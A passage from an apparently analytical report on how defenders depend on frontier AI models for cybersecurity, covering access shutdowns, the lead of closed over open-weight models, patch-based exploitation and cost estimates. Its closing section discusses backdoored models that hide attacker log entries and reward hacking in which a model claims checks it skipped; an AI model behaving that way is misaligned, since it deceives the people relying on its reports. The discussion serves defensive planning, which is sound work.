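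Nobody appears to have measured how much any of these losses harmed defensive work. Defense One wrote only that the change at the NSA "could disrupt" some of the agency's work, and added that the agency might have had limited ways to use the technology anyway. No account of the June shutdown mentions a flaw that was missed or an intrusion that succeeded because of it.

The harm may have been small. Defenders had had Mythos 5 for only three days, hardly enough time to build a routine around it. Some of the most important organisations still had Mythos Preview, and everyone else had Opus 4.8. Patching also lagged so far behind finding vulnerabilities that maintainers would have had plenty to fix in June even if nobody had found any new ones.

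For the same reasons, June was a mild test. If a model that hospitals and utilities had used for a year were shut down in 2027, the loss would disrupt many more routines, and fewer people would remember how to work without it. Monitoring services would suffer most, because an intruder who gets in on the first night may be gone before the model is restored.

When the vendor's engineer regained access to Fable 5 after the shutdown, the model was somewhat more restricted than before. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it admits also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. About two weeks after access returned, a Fable model refused requests from Hugging Face's investigators, though nobody has shown that the new filter was responsible.

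### Contracts, exemptions and second suppliers

A defender could ask for a guarantee in its contract with the developer, such as a month's notice before a model is withdrawn or a promise to keep the old version running. The published terms of the trusted-access programmes offer no such guarantee. Anthropic may withdraw access at its sole discretion, and OpenAI does not promise readmission to people it approved and then removed after its own error. Large customers can presumably negotiate better terms, and the "prior arrangements" that may have preserved the NSA's older models could be an example. A contract would help against mistakes and changes of commercial policy, but it can't make a company disobey its government, and compensation can't replace the log analysis a defender missed during a shutdown.

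An exemption agreed in advance could better protect defenders' access against a government order. Anthropic and the administration needed two weeks of intensive negotiation to agree which defenders could regain access to Mythos 5. If they had already agreed on a list by 12 June, those defenders might never have lost access. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was working with the government on a policy framework for similar cases. That framework could include such a list. The list would need to name people as well as organisations, because an American water company may employ a Canadian security engineer.

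An exemption arranged in advance would also have saved OpenCode's investigators time during the break-in. But it does not help anyone left off the list, and small vendors and foreign utilities are the most likely to be missing from it. It also stops applying in a safety pause, because the developer is then worried about the model itself, whoever is using it.

A vendor can use more than one supplier without anyone's agreement. Bianco recommends a fallback for when the main model refuses, which would also work if that model became unavailable. In June it would have worked quite well, since the order applied to only one company. Anthropic found in its own tests that other developers' models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the work that had alarmed the government. But the vendor has to set up the second model in advance, with an approved account and a harness that runs on both. Both suppliers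 may also answer to the same government, as they did on 26 June, when the administration was choosing both Anthropic's and OpenAI's customers.

Some French leaders concluded that Europe needs its own supplier and urged their government to speed up its support for Mistral, the French AI developer. A European vendor that used Mistral's models would be safe from an American export order. However, a French or EU order or a mistake in Mistral's account system could still cut off its access, and Mistral's best model might be weaker than the one the vendor had lost.

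### Public capacity, allies and law

Governments could hold copies of the strongest models, or at least reserve computing power to run them for defence. No government has adopted this in full. The closest US equivalent is a set of promises Anthropic made when the controls ended. The company promised to give government partners expanded early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, assign staff to work with the government's evaluators, and provide "a significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. In Europe, the Commission and ENISA are drafting a blueprint for structured access to advanced models. It includes a secure testing platform, which the Commission's Joint Research Centre is helping to build and which should be ready by the end of 2026, according to Techzine.

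These plans are mainly for testing models. A platform where experts examine Mythos 5 for a month is useful, but the utility needs somebody to keep running a model against its vendor's code. A government copy used this way would keep working through a developer's bankruptcy, a billing dispute or a verification error, but an order from the same government would still stop it unless the order exempted the government's own work. A European copy of an American model would be an export, so the US government would have to permit it first. The copy would also become outdated, and ENISA's experience with version 5.1 suggests that a public body may start out a version behind.

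For allied countries, the direct remedy is an agreement with Washington. The EU held talks with the White House in June, and Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes allied reactions as mixed after the United States showed that it could cut off frontier AI instantly. ENISA eventually got access through discussions with Anthropic after the order ended, but Washington could still issue another. An access agreement would have to bind the American government when it believes its security is at stake, which is when governments are least willing to be bound. It might still be worth having if it required notice or consultation, because even a few days would let a hospital in Manchester move its monitoring to another model. It would not prevent interruptions caused by OpenAI's own errors or pauses.

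Anthropic puts its own hopes in legislation. It wants rules, equal for all frontier developers, that set out when and how a government may block a model, and it argues that defenders need a durable process that gives them certainty about access. To support this it is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google for judging how serious a weakness in a model's safeguards is. The scale has four parts:

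- how far the weakness takes an attacker beyond what existing tools already offer
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it

A weakness that gave attackers nothing new would score low on the first part, and Anthropic says the June case involved such a weakness. A government using the scale would then have had a reason to wait, or to order something milder than a shutdown.

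Anthropic is writing the first draft of the standard, and it has an obvious interest in making recalls of its products rarer. The government would also have to accept scores that companies can influence, and it might have to do so within hours and with incomplete evidence. Early testing alone doesn't solve this. Before Fable 5 launched, Anthropic's staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, and the order still came three days after release. But a legal process would at least force the government to state reasons that a developer or a court could challenge.

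Such a law would restrain the government but would not oblige a developer to serve anybody. A legislature could go further and require developers to supply approved defenders, much as many countries require electricity companies to supply households. That would cover cases that Anthropic's proposal leaves out, such as a developer dropping an unprofitable defence programme, or removing people by mistake and refusing to hear appeals. A right to a decision with reasons within a few days would have helped the users whom OpenAI removed in August, and it would cost OpenAI little.

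A duty to supply could not sensibly apply during a safety pause, because it would force a developer to keep running a model it no longer trusted. It would also be weakest for the newest models, whose risks neither the developer nor the government yet knows much about. Lawmakers could more easily protect access to models that have been in use for some time. In June, Opus 4.8 stayed available and some defenders kept Mythos Preview, though no law protected that access. A developer would find it much easier to accept a duty to keep such models running for approved defenders, with notice before retirement, than to make a promise about its latest model. The vendor could then build its routine around a dependable model, although it would never be the best one available.

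## How long does a cooperative developer's lead protect defenders?

An older model is good enough for the pump software's vendor as long as attackers have nothing better. How long that lasts depends on the capability lead, which is the time between a cooperative developer's model gaining an ability and attackers getting a model that has it too. The vendor and the utility have to do all their work in that time, from getting an account to installing the update on the technicians' computers.

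### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the gap between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", a limited time when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Her idea adds a deadline to the adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues proposed.

Toner argues that once somebody has reached an AI ability, matching it gets cheaper. She writes that a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. To keep such an ability away from criminals for good, a government would have to police more and more people. She would rather delay the spread a little and use the delay well.

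Her buffer begins before the capability lead does, as soon as somebody can clearly forecast the dangerous ability. Better forecasts therefore lengthen it, and so does holding back open releases for a while. Much of the work she wants done in that time needs no AI, such as teaching infrastructure companies about the coming threat and planning how to recover from a large attack. The water utility could do both before the model exists. But nobody can hunt for flaws with a model that doesn't exist yet, so that work has only the capability lead. For each flaw, defenders finish in time if:

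> waiting for access + finding + verifying + patching + installing < capability lead

Time is counted from when the cooperative developer's model reaches the ability, so the wait includes any weeks the developer spends testing the model in private. Patching includes testing the repair and releasing it. If the total exceeds the lead by ten days, attackers have ten days to find and use the flaw, and the harm depends on whether anyone does. Extra effort is worthwhile where it can shorten the total substantially, so cutting the search from two days to one hardly matters if installation takes three months.

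### What a published patch gives away

Defenders' own repairs can bring the danger forward, although under the condition, the end of the lead is a fixed date. Before the patch, a criminal has to search the whole program for the mistake in the login check. Once the patch is out, the criminal can compare the old and new versions to see what changed and work out what the change prevents. Most cyberattacks already use known flaws that companies haven't patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

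Comparing the old and repaired versions of a program to find the flaw used to be slow work for a few specialists. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and in a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, 16 of 25 patched flaws took a month or more to exploit. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) report both figures in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study for Anthropic of how much faster models can turn a patch into an exploit. They gave six models 18 security fixes for the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, and counted an exploit only if it broke into the old version and failed on the repaired one.

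Mythos Preview built working exploits for 8 of the 18 Firefox flaws, the first in just under an hour. Claude Opus 4.8, which anyone could buy, built exploits for two with its safeguards switched off. Mozilla publishes fixes in Firefox's source code before it sends them to users. For these flaws, the median gap was 19 days, during which users could not yet install the fix.

The researchers then tested the models on 21 flaws in Windows, whose source code is not public. Mythos Preview turned eight of them into exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000. Opus 4.8 came close several times but never completed an exploit. Under Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, an organisation typically needs seven days to offer a patch to 90% of its machines, and the forced restart comes on day 11. Xiao and colleagues consider this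 fast by current standards.

The Firefox test used a stripped-down version of one browser component, and the Windows flaws are useful only to someone who already has an account on the machine. A real attacker must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. But real attacks can still come within a day of a flaw's disclosure. Digital Today, citing Google's *M-Trends 2026* report, says attackers exploited a flaw in the AI development tool Langflow 20 hours after its disclosure, and one in a tool called Marimo after 9 hours and 41 minutes. It doesn't say whether AI wrote those exploits.

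By October attackers no longer needed a hosted model for this. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman et al., 2026), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, used GLM-5.3, the successor to the open-weight model that Hugging Face had turned to in July. The model built working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped.

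A model too weak to discover a flaw may still be able to exploit it once a patch shows where it is. Defenders therefore need to install the patch before the developer's lead ends or somebody builds an exploit from the patch, whichever comes first. An exploit can appear within a day of the patch's publication, no matter how much of the lead remains.

Keeping the flaw secret for longer would help little. The custom of giving vendors up to 90 days assumes, among other things, that whoever reported the flaw is probably the only person who has noticed it. The security expert Himanshu Anand argues in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* that this is no longer true. The pump software's vendor would do better to warn the utilities that an urgent update is coming, so that they have people ready on the day, and to publish the explanation of the flaw later. The utilities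 could then install the update sooner, though a criminal who got hold of it could still find the flaw by comparing the new version with the old one.

### Estimates of the lead

Most estimates measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, whose parameters stay with their developers. Open-weight models are a sensible stand-in for attackers' abilities because criminals can download them and remove their safeguards. Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026 on its index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for models). Its October 2025 estimate was about three months, according to the summaries in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. But a general index is a poor guide to hacking ability, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and mediocre at breaking into networks.

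*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures hacking ability directly and reports that closed models lead open-weight ones by four to seven months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026, a gap of four months. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of seven months. AISI trusts the second comparison less because it has only a few such networks. It had earlier measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

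These figures predate any attempt by open-weight developers to match the big jump of April 2026, when Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict how soon they will match it. The next open-weight model AISI tested, jointly with its American counterpart CAISI, was Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In a simulated 32-step network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the American models reached step 28.5, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Such scores can't show how many months the lead lasts, but they suggest that it is longer for difficult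 attacks.

The lead may be close to zero for simple flaws. The security company Semgrep tested models on one common mistake, in which a program fails to check whether a user is allowed to see the item they requested. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that rewards finding real flaws and penalises false alarms, while Claude Code's best result was 37%. Semgrep warned that this was one run on one set of code. Its co-founder Drew Dennison told SC Media that Mythos's real strength was building exploits, and that "nothing open-weight is close to that".

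Attackers usually need both abilities, as Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains, so the lead lasts until they have both. The flaw in the pump software is a faulty login check, which an attacker can often exploit with one carefully worded request, whereas exploiting a memory error in a browser takes elaborate work. The pump software's vendor would therefore have much less time than Mozilla.

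Dennison's remark dates from the early summer, and GLM-5.3 appeared in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. The blogger jyn's *a year to fix security* gives its score as 54.4%. CAISI's score for Mythos Preview was 57.2, according to a post reproduced in Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*. The two scores may well not be comparable, since different organisations ran the tests and developers have an interest in good scores. If they are comparable, an open-weight model nearly caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits in a little over four months.

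Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, place GLM-5.3 further behind, using an Epoch index that covers only hacking. If they count those months back from its release, GLM-5.3 had only reached the frontier level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The index combines more than one benchmark, so it is probably the better guide to overall hacking ability, but ExploitBench is more informative about the specific skill that made Mythos Preview alarming.

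Other figures are forecasts. In April Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, estimated that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up in finding bugs, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. In June the AISI official Andrew Strait said open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to Figueiredo (2026), *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*. Anthropic's forecast of 6 to 12 months is instead for when many other companies will have models of Mythos's class. Some of those companies will keep their models closed and well guarded, so criminals might have to wait longer to get access to one.

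In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) argued that by late June restricting the strongest models had become pointless. The Kimi K3 results a few weeks later suggest this was premature. Uren's view looked more plausible by November, when the evaluation company Vals tested models on breaking into two simulated company networks. OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak met about 81% of the objectives and an open-weight DeepSeek model met 73%, according to Mediafax. The gap was wider in the harder network, where OpenAI's model met 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's met 21. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could afford many more attempts with the weaker model.

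Any of these numbers could be too high or too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public benchmarks with private ones and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. AISI made no special effort to maximise the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underrates them slightly. A better harness could also suddenly end the lead without any new model, which is one of Toner's worries. In Semgrep's tests, a good harness made more difference than the choice of model.

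Attackers don't have to rely on open-weight models. Someone who steals a Glasswing member's login has the same model as the defenders that day, so the defenders have no lead over that person. For planning, a lead of four to seven months seems a reasonable assumption for fairly demanding flaws, but the vendor should assume much less for a mistake like the one in its login check.

### An example with 94 days

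The following numbers are illustrative. Say the lead is 150 days. An organisation in Glasswing's second wave got access 56 days after the first wave, so it has 94 days of the lead left.

This example assumes that finding and verifying a flaw takes 24 days. Developing the patch takes 14 days, Anthropic's average for serious flaws in open-source projects, and releasing it takes another 19, as with Firefox. Installation takes 11 days, as under Windows Autopatch. The table compares this case with one in which the vendor uses the full 90 days customarily allowed before disclosure, and one in which a utility can install updates only once a quarter. Xiao and colleagues note that industrial control systems often have such fixed maintenance windows.

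| Days | Automatic updates | Vendor takes 90 days | Quarterly maintenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and verifying | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Writing and releasing the patch | 33 | 90 | 33 |
| Installing | 11 | 11 | up to 90 |
| Total | 68 | 125 | up to 147 |
| Result if admitted at once (150 days) | 82 to spare | 25 to spare | at least 3 to spare |
| Result if admitted 56 days late (94 days) | 26 to spare | 31 too late | up to 53 too late |

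All three defenders meet the deadline if they get immediate access, but only the one with automatic updates meets it after the 56-day wait. If the utility moved from quarterly to monthly maintenance, its total would fall to at most 87 days, just within the deadline, even if the vendor's model did not improve.

The result depends heavily on the estimated lead. If the lead is about 120 days, the bottom of AISI's range, late admission leaves 64 days, and even the organisation with automatic updates finishes four days too late. If it is about 210 days, the top of the range, late admission leaves 154 days, and all three organisations finish in time. A defender can't tell in advance how long the lead will be.

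The figures in the table come from very different kinds of software, so no real product has these totals. They also leave out the time flaws spend waiting for repair. One flaw may take 68 days, but a team that can repair ten flaws a month and receives a hundred will still be repairing some of them long after the lead has ended. Even with 26 days to spare, defenders can be exposed if the fix is visible in public source code, as with Firefox, because attackers can study it for 30 days before the last machine restarts.

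Some evidence suggests that defenders used their head start in 2026. Anthropic says that Glasswing gave them time to find and fix flaws before similar models spread. The post reproduced by Mediafax summarises a study of 13 big firms with early access, which used 267 Chinese technology firms that could not join as a comparison group. Relative to that group, the 13 firms' disclosures rose by about 120%, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm a month on a base of 29. Compared with 26 large firms from outside China, which are more like the 13, the gain was only about 40%. Anthropic also chose the firms, so they might have improved faster even without early access. The study counts disclosed flaws and doesn't measure how many customers installed the patches, which jyn argues is the harder part, noting that a patched version of Linux doesn't help a power grid that runs on Windows Server 2012.

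Defenders face a new deadline each time models improve. A stronger model finds flaws that its predecessor missed, and attackers get that ability some months later. If defenders fix each batch of flaws before then, they can stay ahead indefinitely, even if the lead never grows. Otherwise, unfixed flaws accumulate. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in late October 2026 that strained the specialists who respond to attacks. He expects the number of known flaws to keep climbing for a long time before it levels off. The strain could mean that defenders are falling behind, or only that they are finally dealing with flaws that had existed for years.

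### When the reckless developer leads

So far the cooperative developer has been ahead. If a reckless developer reaches a new capability first, the lead is negative, and however fast defenders work, they can't fix the flaws that only its model can find before attackers can exploit them. Something similar can happen without a reckless release, as when OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test.

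Suppose the reckless developer's model can find 1,000 flaws in the software a country's utilities use, and the defenders' model finds 800 of them. Even if every utility installs all 800 patches, 200 flaws remain, and an attacker may need only one. Fixing 80% of the flaws therefore doesn't prevent 80% of the break-ins.

Suppose each of 1,000 flaws has a 1% chance of getting an attacker into a particular utility, independently of the others. If all of them are open, a break-in is practically certain. If defenders patch 800, the chance that at least one of the remaining 200 works is still 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Patching helps more against weaker attackers, whose models find only flaws that the defenders have already fixed.

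Defenders can partly make up for a weaker model if they can read the source code and attackers can't. Xiao and colleagues describe attacks on Windows as substantially harder than attacks on Firefox because their models had to work from the compiled program. A vendor with the source code and a second-best model might find flaws that a better model misses without it. But commercial products contain many open-source components, which attackers can read just as easily, and the advantage ends if somebody steals the code.

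More computing power helps when the weaker model finds a flaw only some of the time. If it has a 20% chance per attempt, ten attempts give it an 89% chance. In the Firefox test, Mythos Preview triggered 7 of the 18 flaws in every one of 50 attempts, while Opus 4.8 triggered only one flaw every time. Much of the difference between them was in reliability, which repetition can improve. Dennison says that a cheap model run ten times can beat an expensive one run once, and he advises using several different models. But repetition doesn't help with a flaw the model never finds, and every extra run produces more reports for people to check. A criminal group may have less computing power than the defenders combined, but the reckless developer probably has more than the pump software's vendor.

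Layered protections reduce the damage that each remaining flaw can do. Defenders can divide a network into separate parts, give each password as little access as possible, or use programming languages that rule out whole classes of error. If such layers cut the chance that each flaw lets an attacker in from 1% to 0.1%, then reducing the number of open flaws from 1,000 to 200 would lower the chance of a break-in from 63% to 18%. Without the layers, the chance would still be 87% with 200 flaws open. Patching with a second-best model is therefore worth much more to a utility that has good layers.

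The calculation is too favourable to defenders in one respect, because it treats the flaws as independent. A flaw in the layers themselves makes all the other flaws more dangerous once an attacker finds it. For example, the utility might separate the pump controls from its office network, but the technicians use the remote-access program to cross that boundary from home. A mistake in the program's login check would let an attacker cross it too.

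## Can open-weight models remove the dependence?

The vendor of the pump software could avoid most of the trouble over approvals and shutdowns by downloading an open-weight model and running it on its own machines. AISI describes open-weight models as a dependable base that providers can't change or retire. Nobody could take back the vendor's copy, so it would keep working through an order like the one of June 2026, a developer's safety pause or a mistake in the developer's account system.

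Downloading a model also solves most of the permission problem, because the operator decides which requests it should answer. But the developer's training still affects how the model responds. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's test tasks, mainly in reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), which is a large part of malware analysis. Operators can often undo such refusals, but missing knowledge is harder to restore. Moonshot AI removed attack-related material from Kimi K3.1's training data, which may limit defenders whatever settings they choose.

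But downloading an open-weight model gives the vendor no lead over criminals, who can get the same file on the same day. A developer also had to decide to release that model, and the vendor will get a better one only if a developer decides to release it.

### Semgrep's tests

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, tested how well models could find places where a program fails to check whether a user may see the record they ask for. This flaw is hard to spot because the code contains no dangerous command. According to Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026), the company gave all the models the same instructions and the same open-source applications, whose real flaws it already knew.

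Semgrep ranked the models by F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the model reports. Suppose the pump software has 20 such flaws, and a model reports ten, of which eight are real. Its precision is 80% and its recall is 40%. Then:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 53%

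A model can't get a high F1 by reporting everything or by reporting only the one flaw it is sure of.

GLM-5.2 scored 39% in June, at a cost of about $0.17 per real flaw found. Claude Code scored 37% with Claude Opus 4.6 but only 28% with newer Opus models. The next-best open-weight model scored 23%. Semgrep's own product, which first lists the places where outside requests enter a program and then has a model examine them, scored 53% with Opus 4.8 and 61% with GPT-5.5. Semgrep has an interest in showing that the harness matters most, but its product's lead is large.

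The two-point difference between GLM-5.2 and Claude meant very little. When Semgrep ran the same benchmark again in August, GLM-5.2 scored only 26.8%, although its weights had not changed, and its successor GLM-5.3 scored 23.8%. Claude Opus 5, a newer hosted model, scored 65.6%. It found 59% of the real flaws, against 16% for GLM-5.2 and 24% for Kimi K3, the best open-weight model in that run. If the vendor had chosen GLM-5.2 because of the June result, by August it would have been using a model that missed most of the flaws the best hosted model could find. GLM-5.2 was still cheaper, at $0.23 per real flaw against $0.44 for Claude Opus 5.

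Running an open-weight model several times makes up some of the difference. Semgrep scanned the hardest repository in *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) five times with each model. Over the five scans, GLM-5.2 found about six of the 27 known flaws and Opus 4.8 about four. Opus reported nearly the same flaws every time, while GLM-5.2 found some of its extra ones in only one or two scans. All the models together missed 19 of the 27. The test predates Claude Opus 5 and covers one repository that Semgrep chose because models did badly on it.

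Semgrep tested only detection, and Dennison cautioned in SC Media that a model good at detecting flaws may still struggle to confirm them or build a reliable demonstration. The vendor's staff then have to spend more time checking what the model can't prove. This caution applies less to GLM-5.3, which by October was turning Firefox patches into working exploits.

### Were the small models told where to look?

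AISLE, whose scanner found the old flaw in curl, made a stronger claim for small models soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, tested eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, on a flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system FreeBSD. All eight recognised it, including the smallest, which uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

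But AISLE had given the models the faulty function in isolation, with some explanation of where its data came from. For other flaws, the prompts included hints about what to consider. Fort says this makes the results an upper bound on what the models could do in a full scan. On a subtler flaw in the related system OpenBSD, only OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120b worked out the whole problem, and one model's output described the code as robust.

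After a reader objected, Fort also tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD function. GPT-OSS-120b correctly called it safe in all three attempts, but three of the other open-weight models reported a flaw every time. Their detection of the original flaw is therefore weak evidence that they can recognise it, because they reported a flaw in the function both before and after the repair.

AISLE then removed most of the help. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that sends every file in a project to a cheap model, asks it to look for flaws, and has it re-examine each finding several times. Given the whole file of 1,653 lines, GPT-OSS-120b found the FreeBSD flaw in three runs out of three and did not flag the repaired version. The scanner also went through all of the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system. Reviewers checked the 30 to 40 highest-ranked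 findings, and several were real and previously unfixed. The whole follow-up, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost AISLE less than $100 in model fees.

That kernel scan is the best evidence that a cheap model can find new flaws without being told where to look. However, it ran on GPT-5.4-nano, a hosted OpenAI model. The open-weight models later recognised one of the new bugs, but only after AISLE gave them the right file.

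*System Over Model, Tested*, by a security researcher who writes as clearbluejar, describes a smaller version of the missing experiment. He ran AISLE's scanner with two open-weight models, each small enough for a single consumer graphics card, on about 50 FreeBSD files that included the faulty one. Both missed the flaw the first time. One of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, reported a safety check that the code doesn't contain. It found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of the faulty file, so its first miss seems to have been bad luck.

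False alarms were the bigger problem. Gemma's first run reported 30 findings as valid, but only one was a real defect. The researcher added a step, much like Cloudflare's Trace stage, in which the same model traced whether an attacker could reach each flaw. This cut the 30 findings to five. When he fed in the known flaw separately, the step kept it in all five tests. He teaches a course on such methods, so he may have an interest in promoting them, but he published his failed runs as well as the code. The result is encouraging for vendors with time to build and tune a harness, but those that simply download a model and ask it for bugs will mostly get false alarms.

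### Comparisons from late 2026

The FreeBSD flaw was public by the time of these tests, and a model might also have seen Semgrep's open-source applications in training. Searching for unknown flaws avoids both problems. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (November 2026) tested seven models on finding flaws in the Windows kernel without its source code. Every model had the same tools and an isolated pair of virtual machines, and the harness replayed each reported crash on fresh machines to confirm it. Together, the models found 146 previously unknown bugs. The three open-weight models found 13 to 19 different bugs each, and the leading closed models found 25 to 116 each.

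This gap, measured on harder tasks, is much larger than Semgrep's June test suggested. Still, an open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, found bugs at the lowest cost. The study estimated that its finds would earn more in rewards than those of the closed Grok 4.7, at a twentieth of the cost. Models also missed different bugs. For 77 of 110 findings, another model had inspected the same function without reporting a bug there. A vendor could therefore find many bugs by using two or three open-weight models together, but would probably miss the flaws that only the best closed model finds.

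*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It is probably the study in which early-access firms' disclosures of flaws roughly doubled relative to those of Chinese firms without access. The comparison firms lacked Mythos but could have used open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. If such models were a full substitute, the difference should have been smaller. This inference is weak, because Chinese and Russian firms may have different disclosure habits and part of the study period came before GLM-5.2. Mosk also found that the early-access firms fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, so the extra discoveries did not overwhelm them.

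Open-weight models look closer to the best models when the task is investigating break-ins. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security company Graphistry found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models on investigation tasks. This is one company's evaluation, but it fits Hugging Face's experience with the same model in July. Investigators mostly need a model to read a lot of text and explain unfamiliar code, and don't need it to invent new attacks.

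### What it takes to run one

GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and uses 40 billion of them for each token, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This reduces the computation, but the machine still has to hold all 753 billion in memory, which takes about 750 gigabytes at one byte each. A common form of compression halves that, with some loss of quality. An ordinary laptop has perhaps 16 or 32 gigabytes. In *GLM 5.2*, the programmer okuvshynov writes that GLM 5.2, which is about the same size, was "way too slow" on his own machine and that he paid a hosting company to run it.

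Eight data-centre graphics chips with about 140 gigabytes of memory each would hold the model and leave room for the logs. The table compares buying such a server with renting one for a 48-hour emergency. The prices are rough assumptions, meant to show which costs matter: $400,000 for a server that lasts four years; $50,000 a year for power, space and repairs; $4 an hour for each rented chip; and $150,000 a year for an engineer who works 220 days.

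| Setup | Equipment | Staff | First year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented for one emergency | $1,500 | $15,000 (22 days of preparation and drills) | $16,500 |
| Owned and always on | $150,000 | $150,000 (one full-time engineer) | $300,000 |

Most of the cost of the rented setup is preparation. Somebody has to choose the model, write its instructions, connect it to a copy of the logs, and test it on realistic attack material. They also need to download the weights in advance, because 750 gigabytes take almost 17 hours over a connection of 100 megabits a second, a good speed for a small-town utility. The server should be separate from the network under attack, or the intruder may be able to interfere with the investigation.

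The water utility can't justify either setup for itself alone. If 300 utilities shared the owned server through a security firm or an industry body, each would pay $1,000 a year. But one engineer could not investigate several break-ins at once, so a campaign against many utilities would overload the service.

Paying a hosting company by the token is cheaper still. AISI estimated that running GLM-5.2 through 100 million tokens of a simulated attack would cost $46, compared with roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6. Several companies can host the same open-weight model, so no single host has as much power over a defender as Anthropic or OpenAI does. But the investigator would again be sending stolen passwords to another firm during a break-in. Rented chips carry some of the same risk, although the investigator controls what runs on them.

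Reviewing code can take much less equipment. In *Beyond Fable*, Nohl used a small Qwen model running on a MacBook with 32 gigabytes of memory to review two web applications, of about 150 and 85 source files. Each review took under 90 minutes. The model reported about as many findings as Claude Opus 4.6, but these are raw counts, and nobody checked every finding.

The small models on the laptop needed a good deal of help. They worked from a 600-line guide to security reviews, which had to be split into six narrow tasks with exact file names. When Nohl's team gave another small model the whole job at once, it lost track of its instructions. In the most effective version, a hosted frontier model wrote the tasks and merged the results. It received file names and the program's structure but no source code. Claude Fable 5 did this work without refusing, despite its restrictions on security tasks.

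A vendor that copies this arrangement keeps its code private but still relies on a hosted model's developer. It relies on the developer less than before, because it can save the written tasks and reuse them after losing access. An open-weight model might also do the planning. Nohl thought the larger GLM-5 was nearly suited to both roles, except that it cited output from scanning tools that had left no output files. That kind of mistake is unacceptable in an investigator's report to the police.

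### Hidden behaviour and Chinese suppliers

A model's behaviour is hard to check even when its weights are public. Nobody can read 753 billion numbers and tell what the model will do in every situation. A developer, or someone who tampered with the training, could in principle add a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. The utility's log reader might work well for years and then ignore every entry that contains a certain file name. Cutting the model off from the internet would keep it from sending data out, but it could still report that the logs were clean when they weren't.

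The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) accepts that Chinese models could contain such backdoors but argues against banning them for that reason. Under a ban, Hugging Face could have used only the American models that refused much of its work. The seriousness of the risk depends on how the model is used. An investigator can give it a read-only copy of the logs and compare its conclusions with those of a model from another country. It would be reckless to let any model, from any country, change settings on the pump controls without someone approving the commands.

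More ordinary faults may cause trouble sooner. Semgrep notes that Z.ai itself reported more "reward hacking" in GLM-5.2 than in the previous version. Reward hacking is scoring well in training without doing the task, for example by reading protected answer files. A model that does this might report to an overnight monitoring service that it has checked logs it only skimmed.

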